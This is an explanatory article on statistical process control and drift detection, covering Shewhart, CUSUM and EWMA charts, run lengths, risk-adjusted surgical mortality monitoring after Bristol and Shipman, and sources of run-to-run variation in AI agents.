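# Statistical process control and drift detection in factories, medicine and drug safety, and what carries over to monitoring AI agents

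## What it means to detect a persistent shift

Statistical process control is a family of methods, first used in manufacturing, for deciding from a running record of measurements whether the process behind them has changed. According to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories included a sketch of a modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924 and followed it with a book in 1931. Hospitals and drug regulators later faced the same problem in their own records, as did the operators of machine-learning systems, who call it drift detection. Drift here means a persistent change from past behaviour, sudden or gradual, rather than a single odd result.

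An invented example shows the difficulty. An inspector tests 100 parts every day and writes down how many fail.

| Week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 35 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 37 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 49 |

Failures averaged five a day in the first three weeks and seven a day in the last week. The increase could reflect a real change or just chance. The worst day of the last week had nine failures, but so did a day in week 3. However, every day in the last week had at least five failures, while nine of the earlier 21 days had fewer. If every part had a steady 5% chance of failing, a week with 49 or more failures would occur about once in eighty weeks. Allowing for the fact that the 5% is an estimate from only 21 days raises that to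 roughly one in thirty. An inspector who checks every week will therefore eventually see such a week even if nothing is wrong.

Judging by eye is even less reliable. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of control charts in hospitals, describes how people fix on the most extreme and most recent points in a series, whether or not those points lie within its usual range.

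### Baseline, common causes and special causes

The first three weeks serve as the baseline, which NIST describes as a snapshot of how the process typically performs. The inspector compares new observations against it. Before live monitoring starts, the analyst computes provisional limits from past data, investigates any point outside them, discards points traced to a specific cause, and computes the limits again. If a jammed feeder caused the nine failures in week 3, that day should come out of the baseline. If nobody finds a cause, it stays in, because days like that are apparently part of how the process runs.

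That decision rests on Shewhart's distinction between common-cause and special-cause variation. Common-cause variation is always present in a stable process. It comes from small differences in material, temperature and handling that make one day's count three and another's seven. Special-cause variation has a specific cause that can be found, such as a worn tool or a new supplier. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* uses the older terms, chance causes and assignable causes. A special cause is worth finding, but common-cause variation will not shrink until someone redesigns the process. An operator who readjusts the machine after every bad day usually makes the output worse, which W. Edwards Deming, who did much to spread Shewhart's ideas, called tampering.

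A process that shows only common-cause variation is "in control", which NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* says means only that the process is statistically predictable. If the customer accepts at most one bad part in a hundred, the inspector's first three weeks are in control but unacceptable throughout, and no alarm will reveal this because nothing has changed. To judge whether the level is good enough, the inspector has to compare the stable process's output with a specification that comes from outside the process. A lasting fall from five failures a day to two would also be drift, even though it looks like an improvement. The inspector should want to know the reason, since a faulty test bench that passes bad parts would produce the same record as a real improvement.

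### False alarms, delay and average run length

Any alarm rule can signal when only common causes are at work, or fail to signal when a special cause is present. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, part of a guide to process control in healthcare, compares these errors to the false positives and false negatives of a medical screening test. No rule eliminates both. In monitoring, the second error mostly appears as delay, because a rule that misses a change in one day's count may still detect it a few days later.

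The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a day's failures reach some threshold. With a threshold of ten and a true failure rate of 5%, the inspector will get a false alarm about every 35 days. If the rate then rises to 7% and stays there, the rule will take about six days on average to trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold to twelve increases the gap between false alarms to about 234 days, but it also increases the average wait after the change to 21 days. Neither threshold would have triggered an alarm in week 4.

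The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of observations until an alarm. It should be long before a change and short after one. If the points are independent and each has a chance α of giving a false alarm, the ARL before a change is 1/α. If each point after the change has a chance β of missing it, the ARL after the change is 1/(1 − β).

In the best-known case, an inspector plots one point a day and treats any point more than three standard deviations from the mean as an alarm. If the process is stable and the points are independent and normally distributed, each point has a 0.0027 chance of causing a false alarm, or 1 in 370, so the mean wait for a false alarm is 370 days. Individual waits vary widely. Half end within about 256 days, and nearly a quarter end within the first 100. Monitoring more measures shortens the wait, so with ten independent measures under the same rule, the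 inspector should expect a false alarm every five weeks or so.

The usual 5% standard for a one-off experiment fails when someone applies it every day. A test at that level gives a false alarm on one stable day in twenty. The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. Vaccine-safety teams avoid this problem by using sequential tests, which set their thresholds to account for repeated testing.

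The limit of three standard deviations is a convention. Shewhart chose it on a mixture of theory, evidence and pragmatism because it kept both false alarms and missed shifts fairly rare. He thought the choice depended largely on the cost of an unnecessary search. NIST calls the corresponding probability "a purely arbitrary number" that management could set elsewhere, depending on how much risk it will accept.

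The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common shifts are. *Two Types of Errors* reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each, half of which contained a shift of two standard deviations over the last 12 points. Rules that detect runs of points on one side of the centre line signalled on 885 of the 1,000 shifted charts and 73 of the 1,000 stable ones, so a signal was about twelve times as likely on a shifted chart. About twelve signals in thirteen were real in the simulation, but only about one in nine would be if one chart in a hundred contained a shift and the rules and type of data stayed the same.

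### One bad day, a step or a slope

Special causes can have brief or lasting effects. A power cut may ruin only one day's parts. A new supplier may raise the failure rate overnight and keep it high, while a tool that wears down raises it a little each week. Only the last two are drift, but all three may deserve an investigation.

The inspector's weekly totals of 33, 35, 37 and 49 fit either a step at the start of week 4 or a slow rise that began earlier, and four weeks of data are too few to tell which. If the rise began earlier, the baseline already includes part of the change, so comparing against it understates the change. This makes gradual drift hard to measure, especially if the analyst keeps updating the baseline with recent data, because the baseline then rises along with the failures.

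Checking one point at a time works well for detecting large changes, including brief ones, but a modest lasting shift is easier to see in the pattern of many points. In an example from NIST, the first 25 of 30 points on a chart lie above the centre line and the last five lie below it. The process is not in control, even though every point is within the limits. Several later methods add up such small, consistent departures.

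*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general form of the problem. Each completed piece of work produces a score Z. The scores follow one distribution, F₀, up to some unknown time κ, and another, F₁, after it. The monitor computes a statistic W from all the scores so far and raises the alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. A higher b reduces false alarms but delays detection. The methods differ mainly in how they compute W and what they must assume about F₀ and F₁.

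### Why an AI agent gives different results on the same task

Xie studies a newer kind of process. A language model is a program that takes a text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. For example, it runs a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. The harness is the software around the model, including its system prompt, tools, memory and settings. If the inspector checked 100 of an agent's coding tasks each day instead of 100 parts, the table could look the same.

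Some of the variation is deliberate. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the sums, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Operators who run their own models can remove this source of variation,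 but doing so slows the models down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models.

Small differences grow, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent configurations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Over all 500 tasks, the gap in success rate between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0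 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

Changing web pages and tool timeouts make an agent's results vary, but the results can vary even without them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the software to an identical state before each of three runs at one task, and the scores still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. Run times and solutions can vary too. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), three runs at one coding task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

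A real and lasting change can be nearly invisible in single runs, even when its date and cause are known. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. They then switched, as planned, to a larger model of the same family. The average score rose by 0.0091, which was a clear result over that many runs, at 7.1 standard errors from zero. But the rise was less than one standard deviation of the run-to-run variation, and when one run on each model was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

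In live use nobody may announce the change, and the model is only one of the parts that can shift:

- The model. A provider can put a new version behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. OpenAI attaches a "fingerprint" field to its responses to help customers track such changes.
- The harness, when someone edits the system prompt, alters a setting or updates the software.
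- The tools, and the documents or websites that the agent reaches through them.
- The users' tasks. If people start to bring harder work, the success rate falls although the agent is the same.
- The judge, a language model that operators often use to score another model's output. A stricter judge produces more recorded failures from identical work.

Any of these can raise the daily failure count from five to seven, and the count alone does not show which one did. Xie adds user feedback and refusal policies to the list, and suggests treating the effects as changes of regime rather than as isolated errors.

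The simple run-length arithmetic assumes independent observations, but an agent's output can influence what its users ask next, and its memory can carry mistakes from one task into another. With a hosted model, it is also hard to distinguish common from special causes from outside. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but the provider's builds, load and routing could change at any time, and they acknowledge that their measured variation includes whatever changed during the runs. An operator who uses three quiet weeks as a baseline may therefore be unknowingly combining data from two versions of the model.

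## Control charts in the factory

In 1924 Walter Shewhart took on the job of interpreting inspection records from the Hawthorne Works, a factory where Western Electric made telephone equipment for AT&T. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, the first chapter of a textbook on quality control, he saw that the records were of little use for predicting future output. He proposed sampling during production instead of waiting for the end of the run, computing limits from the variation in the samples, and stopping the process when a new sample fell outside those limits.

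Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, used handwriting to explain why a manufacturer needs limits. Someone who tries to write the letter *a* identically many times will fail, for more reasons than anyone could list. Yet the copies vary within a range, and that range distinguishes one person's handwriting from another's. By control, he meant this kind of predictable variation within limits. He also plotted measurements in time order, whereas statisticians normally pooled their observations without regard to order, according to a biography from the University of St Andrews.

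American industry was slow to adopt the charts. By 1937 only about a dozen mass-production industries used statistical quality control in normal operation, and it spread widely only through the training programmes of the Second World War.

### Setting the limits from past data

Engineers establish a baseline in Phase I, then monitor the live process in Phase II. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from the same textbook, works through Phase I for a factory that made electrical coils, using the resistances, in ohms, of 125 coils in 25 groups of five.

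For each group the analyst computes the mean and the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest. The average range, R̄, measures ordinary variation, because coils made one after another should differ only through common causes. The limits for the group means are

grand mean ± A₂R̄,

where A₂ is a constant from a printed table, equal to 0.577 for groups of five. This is a shortcut to three standard errors: R̄/2.326 estimates the standard deviation of a single coil, and dividing that by √5 gives the standard error of a mean of five. A second chart tracks the ranges, with an upper limit of 2.114R̄.

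| Groups in the baseline | R̄ | Limits for group means | Groups outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 3.48 | 18.83 to 22.85 | 3 (range), 22 and 23 (means) |
| Without 3 | 3.29 | 18.96 to 22.76 | 15, 22 and 23 (means) |
| Without 3, 22 and 23 | 3.27 | 18.98 to 22.75 | 15 (mean) |

Group 3 had a range of 8 ohms, above the limit of 7.4. The factory had used a new supplier's materials that day, and management then required new suppliers to document their quality. Removing group 3 narrowed the limits enough that group 15, whose mean of 22.8 ohms had been just inside them, fell outside. Investigators found no cause for group 15's mean, but they traced the low mean of group 22 to an overheated oven and the high mean of group 23 to the wrong die.

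Sources disagree about what to do with such a group. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recommends dropping it, collecting more data and redrawing the chart. Maghsoodloo, in engineering course notes from Auburn University, treats a signal without a cause as a false alarm and keeps the point. Keeping it seems safer, because dropping every unexplained point makes the process look steadier than it is and leads to false alarms later. Even when a process is stable, there is a 6.5% chance that at least one of 25 group means will fall outside three-sigma limits. The choice matters little for the coils, because dropping group 15 only lowers the upper limit from 22.75 to 22.64 ohms.

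### Which units to group together

The method depends on how the analyst groups units before doing any calculations. A rational subgroup is a set of units chosen so that only common causes can make them differ. The usual advice is to take four or five units made consecutively and to leave enough time between groups for something to go wrong, so that a special cause shifts a whole group.

Suppose a machine winds coils on five heads, and one head starts winding them two standard deviations too high. If each group contains one coil from each head, the fault raises the group mean by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the chart of means takes about 57 groups on average to signal. If the five coils in each group instead come from a single head, and the operator samples the heads in turn, the chart takes between three and four groups on average.

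Grouping also determines which variation counts as ordinary. If the only variation were the variation within groups, as measured by the ranges, the group means would have a standard deviation of about 0.63 ohms. The 22 means left in the last row of the table have a standard deviation of 1.08 ohms, and six of them lie more than two standard errors from the centre line, when about one would be expected. Something that changes between groups, perhaps the materials or the temperature, is still adding variation.

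The engineers could look for that cause, or accept it as part of how the process runs and set wider limits. A standard way to widen the limits is to compute them from the changes between successive group means. For the coils, this gives limits of about 17.0 to 24.7 ohms. Wide limits prevent pointless searches, but these would also have hidden the overheated oven and the wrong die, two faults that the factory could fix.

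### Monitoring new coils

Suppose that the engineers find the extra variation and remove it. Single coils then have a mean of 20.9 ohms and a standard deviation of 1.4, and Phase II begins with these values fixed. (Some monitoring systems keep re-estimating the baseline, which brings difficulties of its own.) For single readings, the limits of the Shewhart chart are

mean ± 3 × standard deviation,

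or 16.7 and 25.1 ohms.

The same formula works for counts, though less accurately. For the inspector who tests 100 parts a day with a 5% failure rate, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2 parts, and the upper limit is 11.5, which gives the earlier threshold of twelve failures. False alarms come more often than once in 370 days because the counts do not follow a normal distribution. The lower limit is below zero, so no improvement can trigger an alarm.

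The Shewhart chart treats each reading separately. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward from one reading to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (x_t − mean)/sd − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

The chart tracks a running sum that starts at zero. Each reading adds its distance above the mean, in standard deviations, minus an allowance k, so readings near the mean lower the sum. A second sum uses the distance below the mean to detect falls.

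The allowance is normally half the shift that the engineer most wants to detect. If z is the standardised reading and the mean may have risen by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "shifted" and "not shifted" is δ(z − δ/2). Adding up z − δ/2 therefore accumulates evidence for that shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice gives the fastest average detection of a shift of size δ among all charts with the same in-control ARL. The floor at zero prevents a long run of low readings from pushing the sum so far down that the chart is slow to detect a later rise.

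Here are ten invented coils, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The mean rises at the fifth.

| Coil | Resistance (ohms) | Standard deviations from mean | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 24.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 21.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

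At the seventh coil, for example, the sum is 1.0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. The Shewhart chart never signals, because the highest reading, 24.4 ohms, is below the limit of 25.1. The CUSUM passes 5 at the tenth coil, six readings after the process changed.

S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, in 1959. It plots

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1),

starting from the baseline mean. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The limits are

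mean ± L × sd × √(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]).

The control limits of the EWMA chart start narrow, then widen and soon level off. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the chart of the ten coils first crosses its upper limit at the tenth coil, where the CUSUM also signals.

EWMA and CUSUM charts do not always signal at the same time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a later chapter of the textbook, simulates 15 readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. The EWMA signals at the tenth reading and the CUSUM at the twelfth, while no reading crosses the three-sigma limits. A single series is weak evidence of which chart is better, so the charts have to be compared by their average run lengths.

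### Comparing the charts by run length

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these ARLs for single readings when the mean and standard deviation are known:

| Shift in the mean (sd) | Shewhart, 3 sd | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 | 370.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
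| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also gives fewer false alarms. The software company JMP publishes the same CUSUM figures, 465 and 10. If the customer accepts anything within three standard deviations of the original mean, a one-sigma shift raises the share of rejected parts from 0.27% to 2.3%.

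The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts, and then only slightly. The EWMA with λ = 0.4 has the same false-alarm rate and is at least as fast for every shift in the table up to three standard deviations. Engineers often run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM to detect both small and large shifts, though the combination gives more false alarms than either chart alone. Measuring coils in groups of five and charting the group means also helps detect small shifts. This chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 4.5 groups, but that is about 22 coils, twice as many as the CUSUM needs.

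An older way to make a Shewhart chart more sensitive is to add rules about patterns. Western Electric published its set in a 1956 handbook. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three that supplement the three-sigma limit:

- two of the last three points between two and three standard deviations from the mean, on the same side
- four of the last five points between one and three standard deviations away, on the same side
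- eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line

With all four rules in force, a stable process gives a false alarm about every 92 points instead of every 370. Used alone, the run-of-eight rule would detect a one-sigma shift after about 19 points, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, but it would give a false alarm every 255 points. Some textbooks require only seven points in a row, which shortens the interval between false alarms to 127 points. The CUSUM is better for routine monitoring because it is faster than the run-of-eight rule and gives far fewer false alarms. The rules are more useful in Phase I, where a pattern may suggest what sort of cause to look for.

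A process can also become more erratic while its mean stays the same. If the specification limits lie three standard deviations on either side of the mean, a 32% rise in the standard deviation produces about as many rejects as a shift of one standard deviation in the mean. Douglas Hawkins's method takes the square root of each reading's absolute distance from the mean, rescales it and feeds it into a CUSUM. With a false alarm every 251 points, the CUSUM detects the 32% rise after 33.5 points on average, compared with 158 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity.

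### Short baselines and correlated readings

The published run lengths assume a known mean and standard deviation, but a factory has only estimates. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* found that, in 10,000 simulated baselines, the estimated standard deviation was below the true value half the time and more than 10% below it one time in ten. If the estimate is exactly 10% too low, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are actually at 2.7, and the average run length between false alarms falls from 370 to 144.

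Errors in the baseline mean harm the more sensitive charts most. With 25 single readings in the baseline, the standard error of the mean is 0.2 standard deviations. An error of that size reduces the Shewhart chart's in-control ARL from 370 to about 308, but it cuts the CUSUM's from 465 to roughly 190. The CUSUM accumulates small lasting deviations, and an error in the baseline mean adds the same small deviation to every reading. An engineer who wants to detect small shifts therefore needs a longer baseline than one who only cares about large ones.

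In 2013, Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy proposed a way to set control limits when a longer baseline isn't available. Their method draws many artificial baselines from the real one, calculates how much the limits would have to widen for each, and chooses limits wide enough that the in-control ARL has a 90% chance of reaching its target. In the textbook's example, with 100 baseline readings, this raises the EWMA's multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that the wider limits slowed detection only slightly.

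Autocorrelation, in which each reading resembles the one before it, does more damage than any of these errors. Coils made a minute apart, for example, may share the same wire and oven temperature. Analysts normally estimate the standard deviation of single readings from the differences between neighbours, so the estimate is too low when neighbours are alike. If the correlation between neighbours is φ, the estimate is √(1 − φ) times the true value. Without correlation, one stable reading in 370 falls outside the three-sigma limits. This rises to one in 107 at a correlation of 0.25 and one in 30 at 0.5.

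A CUSUM is unreliable on correlated readings even when the true standard deviation is known, because the deviations add up instead of cancelling. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the sum of a long series has three times the variance of a sum of independent readings, so a stable process will often produce runs that look like a shift.

The simplest remedy is to measure less often. If neighbouring coils have a correlation of 0.5 and it halves with each further coil, measuring only every fifth coil reduces the correlation between successive readings to 0.03. This delays detection, though only slightly when production is fast. Another remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from the previous one and to chart the prediction errors, which should be independent. However, the model soon adapts to the change. With a correlation of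 0.5, a lasting one-sigma shift in the readings moves the first prediction error by 1.15 of the error's standard deviations, but each later one by only 0.58. A third option is to keep the original chart and widen its limits until simulation gives an acceptable ARL. All three methods need a good estimate of the correlation, which requires a long baseline.

Counts have a related problem called overdispersion, in which they vary more than the standard formula allows. Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* (2006) reported that overdispersion can greatly increase false alarms and that many questions about how to adjust for it remained open. Hospitals also have to allow for differences in risk between patients, a step factories can usually skip because their parts are nearly alike.

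### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

Specialists have argued for decades about whether a control chart is a hypothesis test. In 2000 Woodall listed this among the field's disputes, which he described as frequent and often very intense. NIST defines "out of control" as rejecting the assumption that the current data come from the same population as the baseline, which is how a statistician would describe a test. Donald Wheeler, a prominent writer on control charts, denies that a chart is a test. The manufacturing consultant Baudin (2024) replies that computing limits and then checking each new point for a change amounts to a test.

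The case against calling a control chart a test is strongest in Phase I. A test starts from a stated hypothesis about how the data behave, but an analyst with 25 groups of coils is still trying to find out whether one stable process produced them. Shewhart also justified his limits on economic grounds, so a factory can use them without believing that its data are normally distributed.

Phase II monitoring clearly resembles hypothesis testing, since it has a baseline, a threshold and a known rate of false alarms. But the test is repeated indefinitely, so a false alarm and the detection of any lasting shift both become certain eventually, and the usual error probabilities don't apply. Woodall therefore urges designers to use run lengths. For Phase I, by contrast, statisticians usually calculate the probability of any signal in the whole data set.

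This seems to settle most of the practical question. A Phase II chart is a test repeated indefinitely, and whatever it is called, an engineer can design one properly only by calculating run lengths from a statistical model. Wheeler's side is right that the result depends on that model, and the coils show how easily an assumption about ordinary variation can fail.

### What happens after a signal

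Baudin has a more practical doubt about the method. He writes that factories where production operators routinely update control charts are hard to find, and that he has never seen one. A chart is useful only if someone keeps it up to date and knows what to do when it signals. Guidance on what to do usually comes from an out-of-control action plan, a written procedure, sometimes a flowchart, that takes the process engineer from the signal to a correction.

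Phase I supplies the first version of the plan, because each cause that the investigators find becomes something to check next time. For the coils it would contain three entries:

| Signal | First thing to check | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Range too high | The supplier's proof of quality | Change supplier |
| Mean too high | The die | Fit the right die |
| Mean too low | The oven temperature | Reset the oven |

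The operator stops the line and measures the last coil again, in case the meter is at fault. The engineer then works through the plan, corrects any cause they find, and otherwise logs the signal as unexplained. Some causes are beyond the engineer's authority, such as the rule about new suppliers, which needed a management decision. Others involve several changes at once, and the textbook recommends planned experiments for these because testing one factor at a time can miss them.

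A CUSUM also helps to narrow the search. In the ten-coil example, the sum was last at zero at the fourth coil, so the engineer should ask what changed just before the fifth. The new mean is approximately

mean + k × sd + sd × S/N,

where N is the number of readings since the sum was last at zero. This gives 20.9 + 0.7 + 1.4 × 5.5/6, or about 22.9 ohms. A rise of two ohms points to the die, since the overheated oven had lowered the resistance.

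Some automated factories skip the investigation and immediately adjust the machine's settings to correct for the estimated shift. This is fast, but after a false alarm it amounts to tampering, and it can keep people from noticing that a part is worn.

After a repair, the operator can restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed this head start in 1982 for cases where the repair may not have worked. If a one-sigma shift remains, the chart signals after an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, and the average run between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

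## Deaths under surgeons and family doctors: Bristol and Shipman

Two scandals pushed British hospitals and their regulators towards control charts. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s, unusually many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and was caught because of a badly forged will, according to *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012). Each case led to a public inquiry, and the statisticians who worked for both inquiries asked whether the death figures could have revealed the problem earlier.

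The factory's charts cannot be applied directly to deaths, because patients differ from one another far more than coils do. At one British heart centre, trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, while the centre as a whole lost 6.6%. The trainees' rate was lower because they had easier cases, not because they were better than their seniors.

### Scoring each patient against a predicted risk

*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted the CUSUM to patients of unequal risk. Before each operation, a statistical model predicts the patient's probability of death, p. The chart compares the hypothesis that this prediction is right with the hypothesis that the patient's odds of death are R times as high. It uses odds, p/(1 − p), because multiplying a probability can give a result above 100%. Doubling a 60% probability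 would give 120%, whereas doubling the corresponding odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives a probability of 75%.

If the odds are Rp/(1 − p), the probability of death is

Rp/(1 − p + Rp),

and the probability of survival is (1 − p)/(1 − p + Rp). Under the first hypothesis these probabilities are p and 1 − p. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for each outcome, and its logarithm is the patient's score:

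- a death adds log[R/(1 − p + Rp)]
- a survival adds log[1/(1 − p + Rp)]

The scores go into an ordinary CUSUM with a floor at zero and a limit h. For R = 2, the scores of a low-risk and a high-risk patient are:

| Predicted risk | Risk if the odds double | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 40% | 57.1% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

When a patient's predicted risk of death is 2%, it takes 34 survivals to offset one death in the sum, but at 40% one survival is nearly enough. A surgeon who accepts high-risk patients can therefore lose many of them without raising the sum, as long as the deaths match the predictions. High-risk operations also provide more evidence per patient. If the odds of death have doubled, the sum rises by an average of 0.06 per patient at 40% risk and by only 0.007 at 2%.

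The two scores for a patient always differ by log R, so with R = 2, dividing both by log 2 gives 1 − log₂(1 + p) for a death and −log₂(1 + p) for a survival. The chart therefore counts deaths and subtracts a reference value, log₂(1 + p), for every patient. This value is 2.9% for the 2% patient and 48.5% for the 40% patient, both between the predicted risk and the doubled one. It serves the same purpose as the allowance k in the factory's CUSUM.

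### What adjustment changed at one heart centre

The data of Steiner and colleagues covered 6,994 heart operations at a single British centre from 1992 to 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. They took the first two years as the baseline, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, and fitted the model

log[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077X.

X is the Parsonnet score, the sum of points for age, diabetes, kidney function and other risk factors known before surgery. The predicted risk ran from 2.5% for a patient with no points to 86% for one with 71. The original paper prints the slope as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces its risk estimates. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) also gives 0.077.

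They ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death and another to detect a halving. Without risk adjustment, the trainees' chart signalled an improvement around March 1995, which might have led the centre to look for techniques that other surgeons could copy. With adjustment there was no such signal, because the trainees were doing about as well as the model predicted for such easy cases. Adjustment also removed a signal of deterioration that one experienced surgeon's chart had given just before the end of 1994.

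The risk model is an estimate, so Steiner and colleagues refitted it to 1,000 resamples of the baseline patients and redrew the charts each time. The trainees' charts stayed inside the limits at both the 5th and 95th percentiles. The experienced surgeon's result was less certain because the chart's 95th percentile briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995. Adjusting for the patient's condition also leaves some bias. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case was recorded as the consultant's, which makes trainees' results look better and their supervisors' results look worse.

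With a limit of 4.5, the first chart had an in-control average run length of about 9,600 operations, or one false alarm in roughly nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after an average of 215 operations. For patients of average risk, doubled odds mean a death rate of 12.4% instead of 6.6%, so those 215 operations would include about 12 extra deaths. A lower limit would prevent some of these deaths but lead to more needless investigations. Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001), in *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, recommend making this choice openly by plotting the expected excess deaths against the expected number of "innocent doctors investigated" for each possible limit. They also found that a drastic change in the mix of patients can alter the run lengths so much that the limit needs resetting, even though each score already allows for risk.

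Gombay and colleagues object that false alarms can often come early even when the average wait for one is several thousand operations. When they simulated the same chart with patients drawn from all seven years, the mean wait for a false alarm was 6,967 operations but the median was only 4,824. In simulations where the odds of death doubled after the 6,000th patient, 60% of the charts had already given a false alarm before the change. They propose tests that cap the chance of any false alarm at about 5% over 9,600 patients. The test that was best at finding late changes gave a false alarm before the doubling in only 1% of runs, but it then needed an average of 847 operations to detect the doubling, compared with 188 for the CUSUMs that had not already given a false alarm.

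The CUSUM still seems the better choice for surgery. A false alarm leads to an inquiry, after which the hospital resets the chart and carries on, and the 6,000 operations between false alarms take this centre about six years. The slower test would need about 660 more operations to detect the doubling, which at the centre's average risk means about 38 more deaths. The case for the CUSUM would be weaker if every alarm meant suspending a surgeon.

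### Charts that count lives

Many surgeons use a simpler chart, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots expected minus observed deaths. Each survivor raises the line by p, and each death lowers it by 1 − p. A line at +5 means five more patients have survived than the risk model predicted. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, argued that general surgeons should use it more, because it is simple to build and easy to interpret if they keep its limitations in mind.

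The line has no natural alarm threshold. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, added one to a similar chart of 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London. The Parsonnet score predicted 376 deaths, but only 277 patients died. They scaled the predictions by the hospital's own record rather than refitting the score, then compared the latest operations with all the earlier ones. Each comparison used enough recent operations to include 16 expected deaths, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a doubled death rate.

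Over the first 1,338 operations, deaths were 39% below the number predicted by the Parsonnet score. For the next 313 patients, the score predicted 26.4 deaths, or 16 after the same 39% reduction. In fact 27 patients died, and the chart crossed its 99% limit. After another 86 operations, the chart was back within its 95% limits. It crossed the 99% limit only once more, at operation 2,189.

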